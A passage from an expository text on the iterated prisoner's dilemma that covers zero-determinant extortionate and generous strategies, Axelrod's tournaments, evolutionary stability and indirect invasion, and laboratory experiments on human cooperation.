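| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortionate strategy | 1 | 1 |

If two extortioners meet, each player's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They eventually defect in the same round, and then neither cooperates again. This is one reason extortion does poorly in large evolving populations, as Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

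As χ rises, the most an extortioner can earn approaches 13/3 and the opponent's payoff approaches 1. These limits are the most unequal corner of the folk theorem's region, where the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

### Fixing the other player's payoff

A player can also set the opponent's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3. For example, if player 1 cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD, player 2 averages 2 whatever player 2 does. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak noted in the Edge discussion that strategies of this kind were already known, but that the wider family was new to them. Players cannot fix their own payoffs this way. The formula gives valid probabilities only for the strategy of always repeating one's own last move, which does not fix the payoff. Any other strategy would require a probability above 1 or below 0.

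Press suggested that two players who understood this could make a treaty. Each would set the other's payoff at 3, and if one player's payoff fell, that player could lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither could gain directly by breaking the treaty, because neither controls their own payoff. But neither would lose anything until the other responded, so the treaty's only incentive to comply is the threat of retaliation.

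### Generous strategies

A generous zero-determinant strategy measures payoffs from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. If player 1 cooperates with probabilities 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11 after CC, CD, DC and DD, the payoffs satisfy

3 − π₁ = 3(3 − π₂).

Player 1's average payoff is now three times as far below 3 as player 2's, so player 1 never earns more than player 2. Both average 3 if player 2 always cooperates, but if player 2 always defects, player 1 averages only 0.69 and player 2 averages 2.23. Generous strategies of this kind are also partner strategies.

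When both players use zero-determinant strategies, the two equations together determine both payoffs. The table shows these payoffs for the extortionate and generous examples, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other is extortionate | Other is generous |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortionate** | 1, 1 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| **Generous** | 1.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

If extortion and generosity were the only two strategies, each player would earn more by being generous, whatever the other did. An extortioner earns more than a generous opponent but would have earned even more by being generous too.

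### What changes with discounting

With discounting, the first move affects the average payoffs, so the probabilities have to allow for it. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, give a short derivation that also covers two players. Let C₁ be the discounted share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates. This share comes partly from the first round and partly from responses to earlier rounds:

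C₁ = (1 − δ)p₀ + δ[p(CC)·v(CC) + p(CD)·v(CD) + p(DC)·v(DC) + p(DD)·v(DD)],

where p₀ is the probability of cooperating first and the v terms are now discounted shares. Since C₁ is also v(CC) + v(CD), this equation can replace the count of switches in the proof.

For an extortionate relation, the equation requires p(DD) = −(1 − δ)p₀/δ. A probability can't be negative, so p₀ must be 0 and the extortioner has to defect first. By a similar argument, a generous player has to cooperate first.

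An extortioner who defects first can then enforce the same relation by dividing the four original probabilities by δ. At δ = 0.9, the probabilities in the example become 0.94, 0.56, 0.30 and 0, and an opponent who always cooperates still gets 21/11. Below δ = 11/13, the first probability in the example would exceed 1, but other values of φ can still enforce a factor of 3 down to δ = 9/13 (about 0.69).

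Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, derived the minimum discount factor for any payoffs. With the standard payoffs and χ of at least 1, their formula reduces to

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

This applies to both extortionate and generous relations. The minimum δ falls towards 1/2 as the factor χ increases, from 0.86 at χ = 1.5 to 0.56 at χ = 10.

At χ = 1 the threshold is 1, so a player can enforce equal payoffs only without discounting, when a single early gap doesn't matter. If player 1 cooperates first and player 2 always defects, player 1 falls 5 points behind and can't catch up, because mutual defection gives both players the same payoff. If player 1 defects first and player 2 always cooperates, player 1 gets 5 points ahead and can't close the gap, because mutual cooperation also gives both the same payoff.

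Dimou and McAvoy also proved that a longer memory would not make more relations enforceable. Their proof can be understood as keeping a running balance. In the extortion example, player 1 moves the balance towards player 2 by 4 or 13 points when cooperating, and moves it towards player 1 by 7 points or leaves it unchanged when defecting. Player 1 can therefore keep correcting the balance, provided that later rounds count for enough.

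The same principle works in games with more than two moves, though player 1 may need to randomise between moves to get a suitable pair of responses. Dimou and McAvoy proved that if any strategy can enforce a relation, so can one that chooses between two fixed responses. To use it, player 1 needs to know only player 2's last move and the probabilities player 1 used in the previous round. A computer can find the strategy and its minimum discount factor efficiently. The strategy enforces the relation between expected payoffs, so the payoffs in a single short game may be quite far from it.

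### People facing extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested how people respond to these strategies. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, with factors of 1.5 and 3. The students knew they would play many rounds, but not how many, and the experimenters told them nothing about who or what their opponent was.

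The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, so €0.10 corresponds to 1 standard point. The table gives the programs' average payoffs in standard points, together with the long-run averages they would have earned against someone who always cooperated.

| Program | Actual average | Average against full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, factor 3 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Extortionate, factor 1.5 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
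| Generous, factor 1.5 | 2.35 | 3 |
| Generous, factor 3 | 2.37 | 3 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. During the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those playing generous ones.

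People facing the stronger extortionate program earned an average of about 1.28 points a round, excluding the €10 attendance fee, but would have earned about 1.91 by always cooperating. Those facing the stronger generous program earned 2.80. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that cooperating 10% less with the stronger extortionate program cost a person €0.011 a round and the program €0.029. The program therefore lost about 2.6 times as much as the person, close to the ratio of 3 that its strategy was designed to enforce.

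Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment of unfairness. More than half the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues also point out that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, which counts against the explanation that players had too little time to learn that cooperation increased their payoffs.

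However, simple reciprocity could explain much of the difference without any judgement about fairness. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. A player who followed these two rates against every program would, in the long run, cooperate about 37% of the time with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, a gap roughly three-quarters as large as the one observed. The extortionate programs never cooperate after mutual defection, so a reciprocating player easily gets stuck there, while the generous programs sometimes cooperate. People in the experiment did lower their own payoffs by withholding cooperation, but they may not all have known it.

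### Extortion as a threat

Press and Dyson compare extortion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The extortioner implicitly threatens to keep both players near the payoff from mutual defection unless the opponent cooperates. An opponent who treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed and adjusts only to raise their own payoff will give in, but one who thinks the extortioner might change strategy has a reason to hold out.

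Suppose player 2 insists on tit for tat, so that both players earn 1. Player 2 could raise their payoff to 1.91 by always cooperating, while player 1, the extortioner, could raise theirs to 3 by always cooperating instead of extorting. The extortioner has more to gain by backing down, but may not do so if they expect player 2 to give in first. Press and Dyson recommend that an extortioner who meets resistance consider lowering the factor, perhaps to 1. But if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and stopped paying attention, player 2 only hurts both players by holding out.

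Giving in is also risky, because player 1 could earn 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting against someone who always cooperates. The extortionate strategy is therefore not a best reply to unconditional cooperation, so the two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. To give in, player 2 has to believe both that player 1 will carry out the threat and that player 1 won't demand more afterwards. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

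Outside incentives can make extortioners less likely to yield when their partners punish them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes a 49-round experiment in which some players had a chance of a €10 bonus for competitive success. Those who behaved like extortioners finished ahead of their partners. They earned less from the game itself than generous players did in a treatment without the bonus, but extortion was profitable once the bonus was included. Their partners often defected in response, which reduced the partners' own earnings, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Milinski (2021), in a review of research on human extortion, reports that people who are punished in more equal situations use a generous strategy.

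Victims of extortion can lose more by refusing when power is unequal. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could replace their partners. The 13 of them who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who did not. The extortioners cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and their partners in 59.2%. The partners earned 16.1 cents, but those who resisted risked losing their place in the game.

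## Tournaments and evolving populations

How much a strategy earns depends on which strategies it meets. The extortioner, for example, scores very differently against different opponents. The theory so far doesn't determine which opponents to expect, so the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked other people to supply strategies.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that played it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The program with the most points overall won. Under the standard payoffs, steady mutual cooperation gave each player 600 points a match, and steady mutual defection gave each 200. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a match.

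Tit for tat never outscored an opponent, because a player who only copies defections can't defect more often than the other player does. It won by doing fairly well against almost everyone. The eight "nice" entries, which were never the first to defect (leaving aside some defections in the last rounds), took the first eight places. They earned close to 600 points against one another, so their order depended mainly on their scores against the other entries, above all two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers. The table gives the scores of the top three.

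| Program | Against Graaskamp's program | Against Downing's program | Average of all 15 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 597 | 597 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 486 |

Only tit for tat did well against both. If Graaskamp had not entered, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have finished 226 total points ahead of tit for tat.

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the original scores to test other tournament formats. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit for tat.) They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. The finalists were usually nice programs, so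 a few points decided the result. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit for tat 600 to 595, the score that results from cooperating for 198 rounds and then defecting twice. It could gain this advantage only because everyone knew when the match would end.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of matches they won, which put tit for tat last. This objection is weaker, because the payoffs are supposed to measure what the players want, and a player who always defects never loses a match, however little it earns.

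For the second tournament, Axelrod announced that each round would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.9965. In practice he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. The field grew to 63 programs, including the random one. The entrants had read an analysis of the first tournament, and tit for tat won again.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and ran this tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random moves. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, originally third, won 31%, so it could easily have won the original tournament with different random numbers. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether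 its opponent seems random or hostile. The original runner-up fell to twelfth. The researchers had corrected an error in its code, but nobody knows whether that error affected Axelrod's result.

The field suited tit for tat. On average the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat and similar strategies. Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern collection of 209. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three and 75% with four. It did much worse when all 209 entered. Strategies that researchers had trained by computer took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a similar tournament with 176 strategies, which tit for tat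 never won in 50,000 repetitions.

Mistakes also changed the rankings. When 1% of moves went wrong in the field of 63, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. This comparison is slightly unfair to the original entrants, who had no reason to prepare for mistakes.

In a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton University shaped the field by submitting 60 programs that could recognise one another by their moves. Some of these programs then let others on the team exploit them, and the team took the top three places. According to Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), critics felt this violated the spirit of the game, in which players are not supposed to communicate.

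### What winners have in common

Drawing many fields of strategies at random reduces the influence of any one field. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, did this with 195 strategies and about 45,600 tournaments. In each of some 11,400 trials, a computer picked 3 to 195 strategies and a match length of 1 to 200 rounds. The chosen strategies then played four tournaments: one with matches of fixed length, one with mistakes added, one with a random ending, and one with both.

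The researchers scored each strategy by its rank as a fraction of the field, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. In tournaments of fixed length without mistakes, the best strategy had a median score of 0.007. Glynatsi and Knight reported from an earlier analysis of the data that tit for tat had a median of 0.34, so it typically finished about a third of the way down. No strategy did well in all four kinds of tournament.

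Ten of the top fifteen strategies in the fixed-length tournaments had the advantage of having been trained against strategies from the same collection. Two others had access to the number of rounds and defected in the last two. The result is good evidence that complicated strategies can beat simple ones when they are prepared for the kind of field they will face, but weaker evidence about how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

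Glynatsi and colleagues also looked for traits that went with success and used them to revise Axelrod's advice. Axelrod had recommended being nice, returning both cooperation and defection, not envying the other player's score, and not being too clever. They agreed that players should be nice when matches are long and free of mistakes. They also agreed about reciprocity, but advised more generosity when mistakes are common and quicker retaliation when matches are short. They disagreed about envy and cleverness. Winners often behaved slightly like extortioners, probably because they cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, as earlier work on the trained strategies had found. Zero-determinant extortioners, which try to exploit everyone, did poorly.

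The evidence about forgiveness is mixed. Winners tended to cooperate about half the time after an opponent had exploited them, which supports some generosity. But across all strategies, those that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to rank lower. The winners also cooperated at close to the average rate for their tournament, which the researchers interpret as adapting to the environment. Reciprocity may partly explain this, since a player who copies the other's moves will cooperate about as often as its opponents do. These are correlations within one collection of strategies, so changing a single trait would not necessarily improve a strategy's rank.

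Results from the tournaments with random endings fit the thresholds from earlier sections. In the full set, the chance that a match would end after any round ranged from 0 to 1, so δ was below 1/2 in about half the tournaments, and in those steady cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Glynatsi and Knight found that always defect had the second-best median rank in that set. When Glynatsi and colleagues kept only the tournaments with δ of at least 0.9, always defect dropped out of the top fifteen and grim trigger came tenth. The restriction left 1,134 tournaments with a random ending and only 117 that also had mistakes, so the results for tournaments with both are the least certain.

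### Evolutionary stability

In a tournament, a strategy can score well by exploiting opponents that nobody would go on using. So Axelrod also ran the second tournament's programs as a population in which each program's share grew or shrank according to its score. Tit for tat led throughout the 1,000 generations. The only program in the top fifteen that was not nice grew at first, then declined as the programs it exploited disappeared. No new programs could enter the population, so the simulation could not test whether a successful strategy would stay successful against new ones.

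The biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price introduced a test for this in 1973. Suppose everyone in a large population uses strategy A and a few mutants use strategy B. Let E(A, B) be the average payoff of A against B. Both kinds of player meet A almost all the time, so how they do against A matters most, and how they do against B matters only if they do equally well against A. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of these conditions holds:

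- E(A, A) > E(B, A)
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B)

Selection then removes any small group of mutants. A is neutrally stable if the last inequality can also be an equality. Then no small group of mutants can gain an advantage, but some may do exactly as well as everyone else, so selection doesn't affect their numbers.

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable. In any mixture of tit for tat players and unconditional cooperators, everyone cooperates and gets 3, so tit for tat has no advantage. More generally, when two players use the same deterministic strategy, play follows a single path. A mutant that behaves differently only after histories off that path earns exactly as much as everyone else. No deterministic strategy is therefore evolutionarily stable for any δ above 0, provided that players make no mistakes, mutants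 can use any strategy, and more complicated strategies carry no payoff penalty.

In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved the stronger result that, if δ is high enough, every deterministic strategy can be outperformed by some combination of mutants. Lorberbaum later extended the result to strategies that randomise. But Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that the repeated game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, and tit for tat at δ = 0.9 is one of them.

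### Indirect invasion

A neutral mutant is harmless while it is rare, but it can make the population vulnerable to another strategy. Suppose everyone uses tit for tat at δ = 0.9. A few players who always defect would average 1.4, the same as against grim trigger, while everyone else earns 3, so always defect can't spread.

Now let unconditional cooperators drift in, until they make up a share x of the population. Everybody still earns 3. A defector earns 5 a round against an unconditional cooperator, so a few defectors average

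5x + 1.4(1 − x) = 1.4 + 3.6x.

This exceeds 3 if x is above 4/9. For other values of δ, the critical share is 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 1/3 at δ = 0.75 and approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1. García and van Veelen call this kind of two-step entry an indirect invasion.

Any single mutant's descendants are unlikely to drift past the critical share. A neutral strategy is as likely to gain share as to lose it, so its expected share stays constant. In a population of 1,000, the descendants of one unconditional cooperator therefore have only about a 1 in 444 chance of ever reaching 4/9. But mutation keeps producing new cooperators, and only one lineage has to reach that share.

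Defectors that can spread don't always take over. They hurt unconditional cooperators more than tit for tat players, who lose only the first round, so the population becomes less vulnerable as defectors multiply. In the replicator equation, the standard model of a very large population, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. The equation can be solved exactly for these three strategies. If 60% of the population cooperates unconditionally when a few defectors arrive, the defectors rise to about a fifth of the population and then die out, leaving about 26% unconditional cooperators. The defectors take over permanently only if unconditional cooperators start above 8/9. If unconditional cooperators start between 4/9 and 8/9, the invasion reduces their share until defectors can no longer spread, and drift has to raise it again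 before defectors can return.

Cooperation can enter a population of defectors by a similar route. García and van Veelen use the example of suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the other player. It always defects against defectors and against itself, so it can drift into a population where everyone always defects. The second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies. At δ = 0.9, it earns 0.81 against a permanent defector but 2.7 against suspicious tit for tat, which copies its opening cooperation. Its average payoff exceeds the 1 point from mutual defection once suspicious tit for tat makes up more than about a tenth of the population.

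Both examples are instances of a general result. In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), García and van Veelen proved that if δ is high enough, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The theorem applies to any repeated game whose stage game sets individual against collective interests. It guarantees that these mutants exist, but does not establish how long the two invasions would take. The second mutant may cooperate more or less than the original population, so the theorem also gives no reason to expect cooperation to disappear for good.

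### Simulating the cycles

García and van Veelen used simulations to test whether populations leave equilibria by these paths. Each player's strategy was a finite automaton with no limit on the number of states, and everyone in the first generation always defected. In each generation, the computer paired the players at random for a game with T = 4, the other payoffs standard, and δ = 0.75. It then drew each member of the next generation from the current players with probability proportional to payoff. About one newcomer in 10,000 mutated by gaining or losing a state, changing the move in a state, or changing which state came next. A series of these mutations can turn any automaton into any other, so every finite automaton could eventually appear.

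Payoffs rose and fell as the populations moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. To find out why, the researchers first had to decide what counted as a change in a population. They ignored small groups of mutants by looking only at the most common strategies that together made up 90% of the population. They then checked whether each of these strategies was a Nash equilibrium. A computer can find the best reply to a known automaton by estimating how much each of the automaton's states is worth to its opponent and improving the estimates until they settle. If the automaton earns as much against itself as the best reply earns against it, two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium.

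Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations of more than 500 players, and they accounted for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, disadvantageous mutants sometimes succeeded by chance, so play matched the theory less closely. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) found the same perpetual oscillations and concluded that reciprocity alone does not produce high levels of cooperation when mutants can use any finite automaton.

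A small payoff penalty for complicated strategies does not stop the cycles. With the penalty, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than tit for tat in a tit-for-tat population, because they need only one state. Always defect also needs only one state, and van Veelen and García (2012, *In and out of equilibrium II*) found that it becomes the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the penalty is small enough, an almost neutral mutant can still spread by chance, and populations can still leave full defection.

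### How mistakes can protect a strategy

The argument that no strategy is evolutionarily stable depends on histories that never occur. If players sometimes make mistakes, every history sometimes occurs, and a mutant who responds differently to one of them no longer earns exactly the same as the rest of the population. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can in this way make some strategies evolutionarily stable. One of his examples, contrite tit for tat, works much like the penance scheme, in that a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of exploitation.

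After another player's mistake, a player following the penance scheme defects and earns 5, while an unconditional cooperator earns only 3. If 1% of moves are mistakes, the cooperator earns about 0.02 points a round less. Selection therefore works against unconditional cooperators, which makes them less likely to become common enough for defectors to invade.

This protection weakens as mistakes become rarer. A loss of 0.02 points is less than 1% of the payoff, and in a population of fewer than about 150, chance would usually matter more than that loss. With one mistake in 10,000 moves, the population would have to be larger than about 15,000 for the loss to outweigh chance. Mistakes can preserve defection as well as existing cooperation. They make always defect evolutionarily stable, because cooperating with a permanent defector loses points after every history.

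In 1990 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that if players do not discount the future and very rarely make mistakes, any evolutionarily stable strategy of limited complexity must be close to full cooperation. In a less cooperative population, mutants could recognise one another by an unusual move and cooperate from then on, and that single move would not change their long-run average payoff against everyone else. With discounting, the move does lower that average. At δ = 0.9, a tit for tat player loses 0.1 by cooperating first against a defector, so tit for tat can displace always defect only if it starts above 1/17 of the population.

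Evolutionary stability concerns only very small groups of mutants, so a strategy that resists one mutant in a million may still fail against one in a thousand. Pedro Dal Bó and Enrique Pujals therefore asked whether any strategy can resist every mixture of invaders that makes up less than some fixed share of the population. They found that such strategies exist if players are patient and make occasional mistakes. The strategies forgive defections, and those that treat both players alike cooperate. This result is consistent with García and van Veelen's theorem, which assumes that players make no mistakes, but it limits how far the theorem applies outside the model.

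Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund emphasised mistakes in their 1993 study of win-stay, lose-shift. They simulated populations in which each player's probability of cooperating depended on the outcome of the previous round, and regularly introduced mutants. Over long runs, strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift were more successful than tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes when both players use it, but after an accidental defection it keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread by drift and make the population vulnerable to defectors, as they can when the population plays tit for tat.

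With the standard payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, a permanent defector averages 3.11 against it, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and so can invade. Nowak and Sigmund's players did not discount, which lowers the defector's average to 3. A player can then make defection unprofitable by occasionally failing to return to cooperation after mutual defection. Their result is therefore strongest for long relationships with frequent enough mistakes, and is weaker evidence about whether the strict rule, which always returns to cooperation, would survive in short ones.

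### What a simulated population measures

If a population keeps moving between cooperation and defection, a simulation can measure how much time it spends in each state. This is more useful than naming a winner, since which strategy is common at the end depends on when the simulation stops. Suppose spells of cooperation last 2,000 generations on average and spells of defection last 1,000. The population then cooperates two-thirds of the time. If a different kind of mutation produced unconditional cooperators twice as often, and this halved the average length of cooperative spells, the population would cooperate only half the time, although the game and its equilibria would be the same. García and van Veelen argue that how players explore new strategies affects cooperation more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

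Longer simulations are more likely to show cycles, though even Axelrod's short ones with three rounds of memory showed some. In 1993, David Fogel reported that cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but his simulations mostly lasted 200 generations, which was too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren ran his for up to 90,000 generations and found repeated cycles.

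Most theorists assume that mutations are so rare that one strategy has usually taken over before the next mutant appears. Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Nowak relaxed this assumption in 2023 and found that intermediate mutation rates can lead to much more cooperation, even when its benefit only slightly exceeds its cost. Frequent mutation keeps some reciprocating players among the defectors, which makes defection less stable. In the example with δ = 0.9, mutation would only have to keep tit for tat above 1/17 of the population. Tkadlec and colleagues also found that varied groups of cooperators resist defectors better than uniform groups do.

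Extortioners, too, can affect a population more than their final share suggests. Two of the extortioners described earlier, with a factor of 3, eventually earn 1 point a round against each other, just like two defectors. Without discounting, extortioners can therefore drift into a population of defectors. Unconditional cooperators earn 1.91 against an extortioner and nothing against a defector, so they can spread once extortioners exceed 11/21, or about 52%, of the population. As cooperation grows, extortioners lose their advantage because they earn so little from one another. Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in 2013 that extortioners can help populations move from defection to cooperation in this way but do not themselves persist. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that generous strategies replace them in large populations.

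If payoffs can change, generous strategies do not guarantee lasting cooperation either. In 2014 Stewart and Plotkin let payoffs evolve together with strategies, so that players could invest more in cooperation to produce greater benefits. Larger investments raised both the reward for mutual cooperation and the temptation to defect. In many simulations cooperation collapsed, and average payoffs sometimes fell even as the potential reward for cooperating rose.

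## Experiments with people

People in experiments choose their own strategies, whereas the programmer of a simulation decides which new ones can appear. Flood and Dresher ran the first such experiment in 1950. The players, the economist Armen Alchian and a mathematician, knew that the game would last 100 rounds. Backward induction predicts defection throughout, yet both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds. According to a second-hand account (Econlib, 2013), the mathematician tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to respond, and the cooperation they eventually reached broke down just before the end.

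The payoffs were unequal. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, mutual cooperation paid one player 0.5 and the other 1, while mutual defection paid them 0 and 0.5. Some defections may have been the disadvantaged player trying to get a fairer share. One pair of players with unequal payoffs and a known last round is weak evidence about the infinitely repeated game, but the experiment did show early on that intelligent people don't simply follow the backward induction argument.

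### Producing an infinite game in a laboratory

An experiment cannot run for ever, so most laboratories now use a method that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game continues. The probability of continuing is fixed, the players know it from the start, and it serves as the discount factor δ.

An experimenter can also set δ partly by shrinking the payoffs each round. If a game continues with probability 0.9 and a point loses a sixth of its value each round, δ is 0.75, but the game lasts ten rounds on average instead of four. In theory this difference in length doesn't matter, but Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of producing the same δ and found that people defected more, and used grim trigger less, when they expected longer interactions.

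In the first experiment, Roth and Murnighan found that 19% of people cooperated in the first round when the continuation probability was 0.105, and only 36% when it was 0.895. In their next experiment, people cooperated more at 0.5 than at 0.895. But each person played just one game at each probability, against a programmed opponent, and only the best player won a prize.

Later experimenters let people play several games and gain experience. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games with a random end to games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. People cooperated more when the end was random, as the theory predicts. They also cooperated about four times as often at δ = 3/4 as in single-round games.

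### What people learn from experience

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave people much more practice. Their 266 subjects, all undergraduates at New York University, each played 23 to 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The experimenters varied the reward for mutual cooperation, R, and the continuation probability, and ran three sessions with each of the six combinations.

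Grim trigger's threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48. Cooperation can therefore be part of an equilibrium in every combination in the table except the first.

| δ | R | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | 54% | 19% |
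| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, people hardly responded to δ, and with R = 40 they cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer. They responded to δ as expected only after gaining experience.

Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, people learned to defect. First-round cooperation fell from 29% in games that began during the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5% in games that began in rounds 111 to 120. The later rate is about as low as in experiments where people play only once, and it suggests that concern for the other player, which the money payoffs leave out, explains little of what experienced players do.

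When cooperation could be an equilibrium, people did not reliably learn to cooperate. Over the same period, first-round cooperation rose only from 39% to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell between the first game and the last in eight of these 15 sessions and rose in seven. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that experienced players will take up cooperation only if it is an equilibrium, and that even then they may not.

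A point was worth only 0.6 cents, so a player who defected against a cooperator gained about a cent when R was 48 and 11 cents when R was 32. The games were also short, averaging 4.42 rounds at δ = 3/4, and the longest had 23 rounds. Firms or states that have far more to lose and years to build a relationship might cooperate more or less than these students did. The differences between the six combinations are more likely to hold in other settings than the percentages are, since stakes and subjects were similar across all six.

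Other laboratories have found the same effect of experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers for their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018). They estimated how cooperation depends on δ and the payoffs, and applied the estimates to the game Roth and Murnighan had used.

| Predicted first-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
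|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Roth and Murnighan's weak result was therefore probably due to their subjects' inexperience. The last row is less certain because fewer than half the subjects played at least 15 games. Papers by Dal Bó or Fréchette supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

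### Risk dominance

A player who is sure that the other will use grim trigger should cooperate when δ is above 1/2 with the standard payoffs, but should defect if sure that the other will always defect. People in a laboratory are sure of neither, and the equilibrium threshold does not depend on how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare equilibria under this kind of doubt. In a simple game with two strategies, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to use either one. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma by considering only grim trigger and always defect. The table gives the average payoffs.

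| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects | Each equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | δ | (3 + δ)/2 |
| **Always defect** | 5 − 4δ | 1 | 3 − 2δ |

Grim trigger does at least as well as permanent defection if (3 + δ)/2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, that is, if δ ≥ 3/5. Tit for tat has the same threshold, because it earns the same as grim trigger against itself and against a permanent defector.

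In letters, the condition compares the sums of the two rows:

R + (1 − δ)S + δP ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP + P.

The δP terms cancel, leaving R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

The risk-dominance threshold, unlike the equilibrium threshold, depends on S, the payoff to a player who cooperates alone. If S were −4 instead of 0, steady cooperation would still be an equilibrium from δ = 1/2, but it would be risk-dominant only from δ = 7/9. When Blonski, Spagnolo and Peter Ockenfels varied S in an experiment, cooperation changed even though the equilibrium threshold did not.

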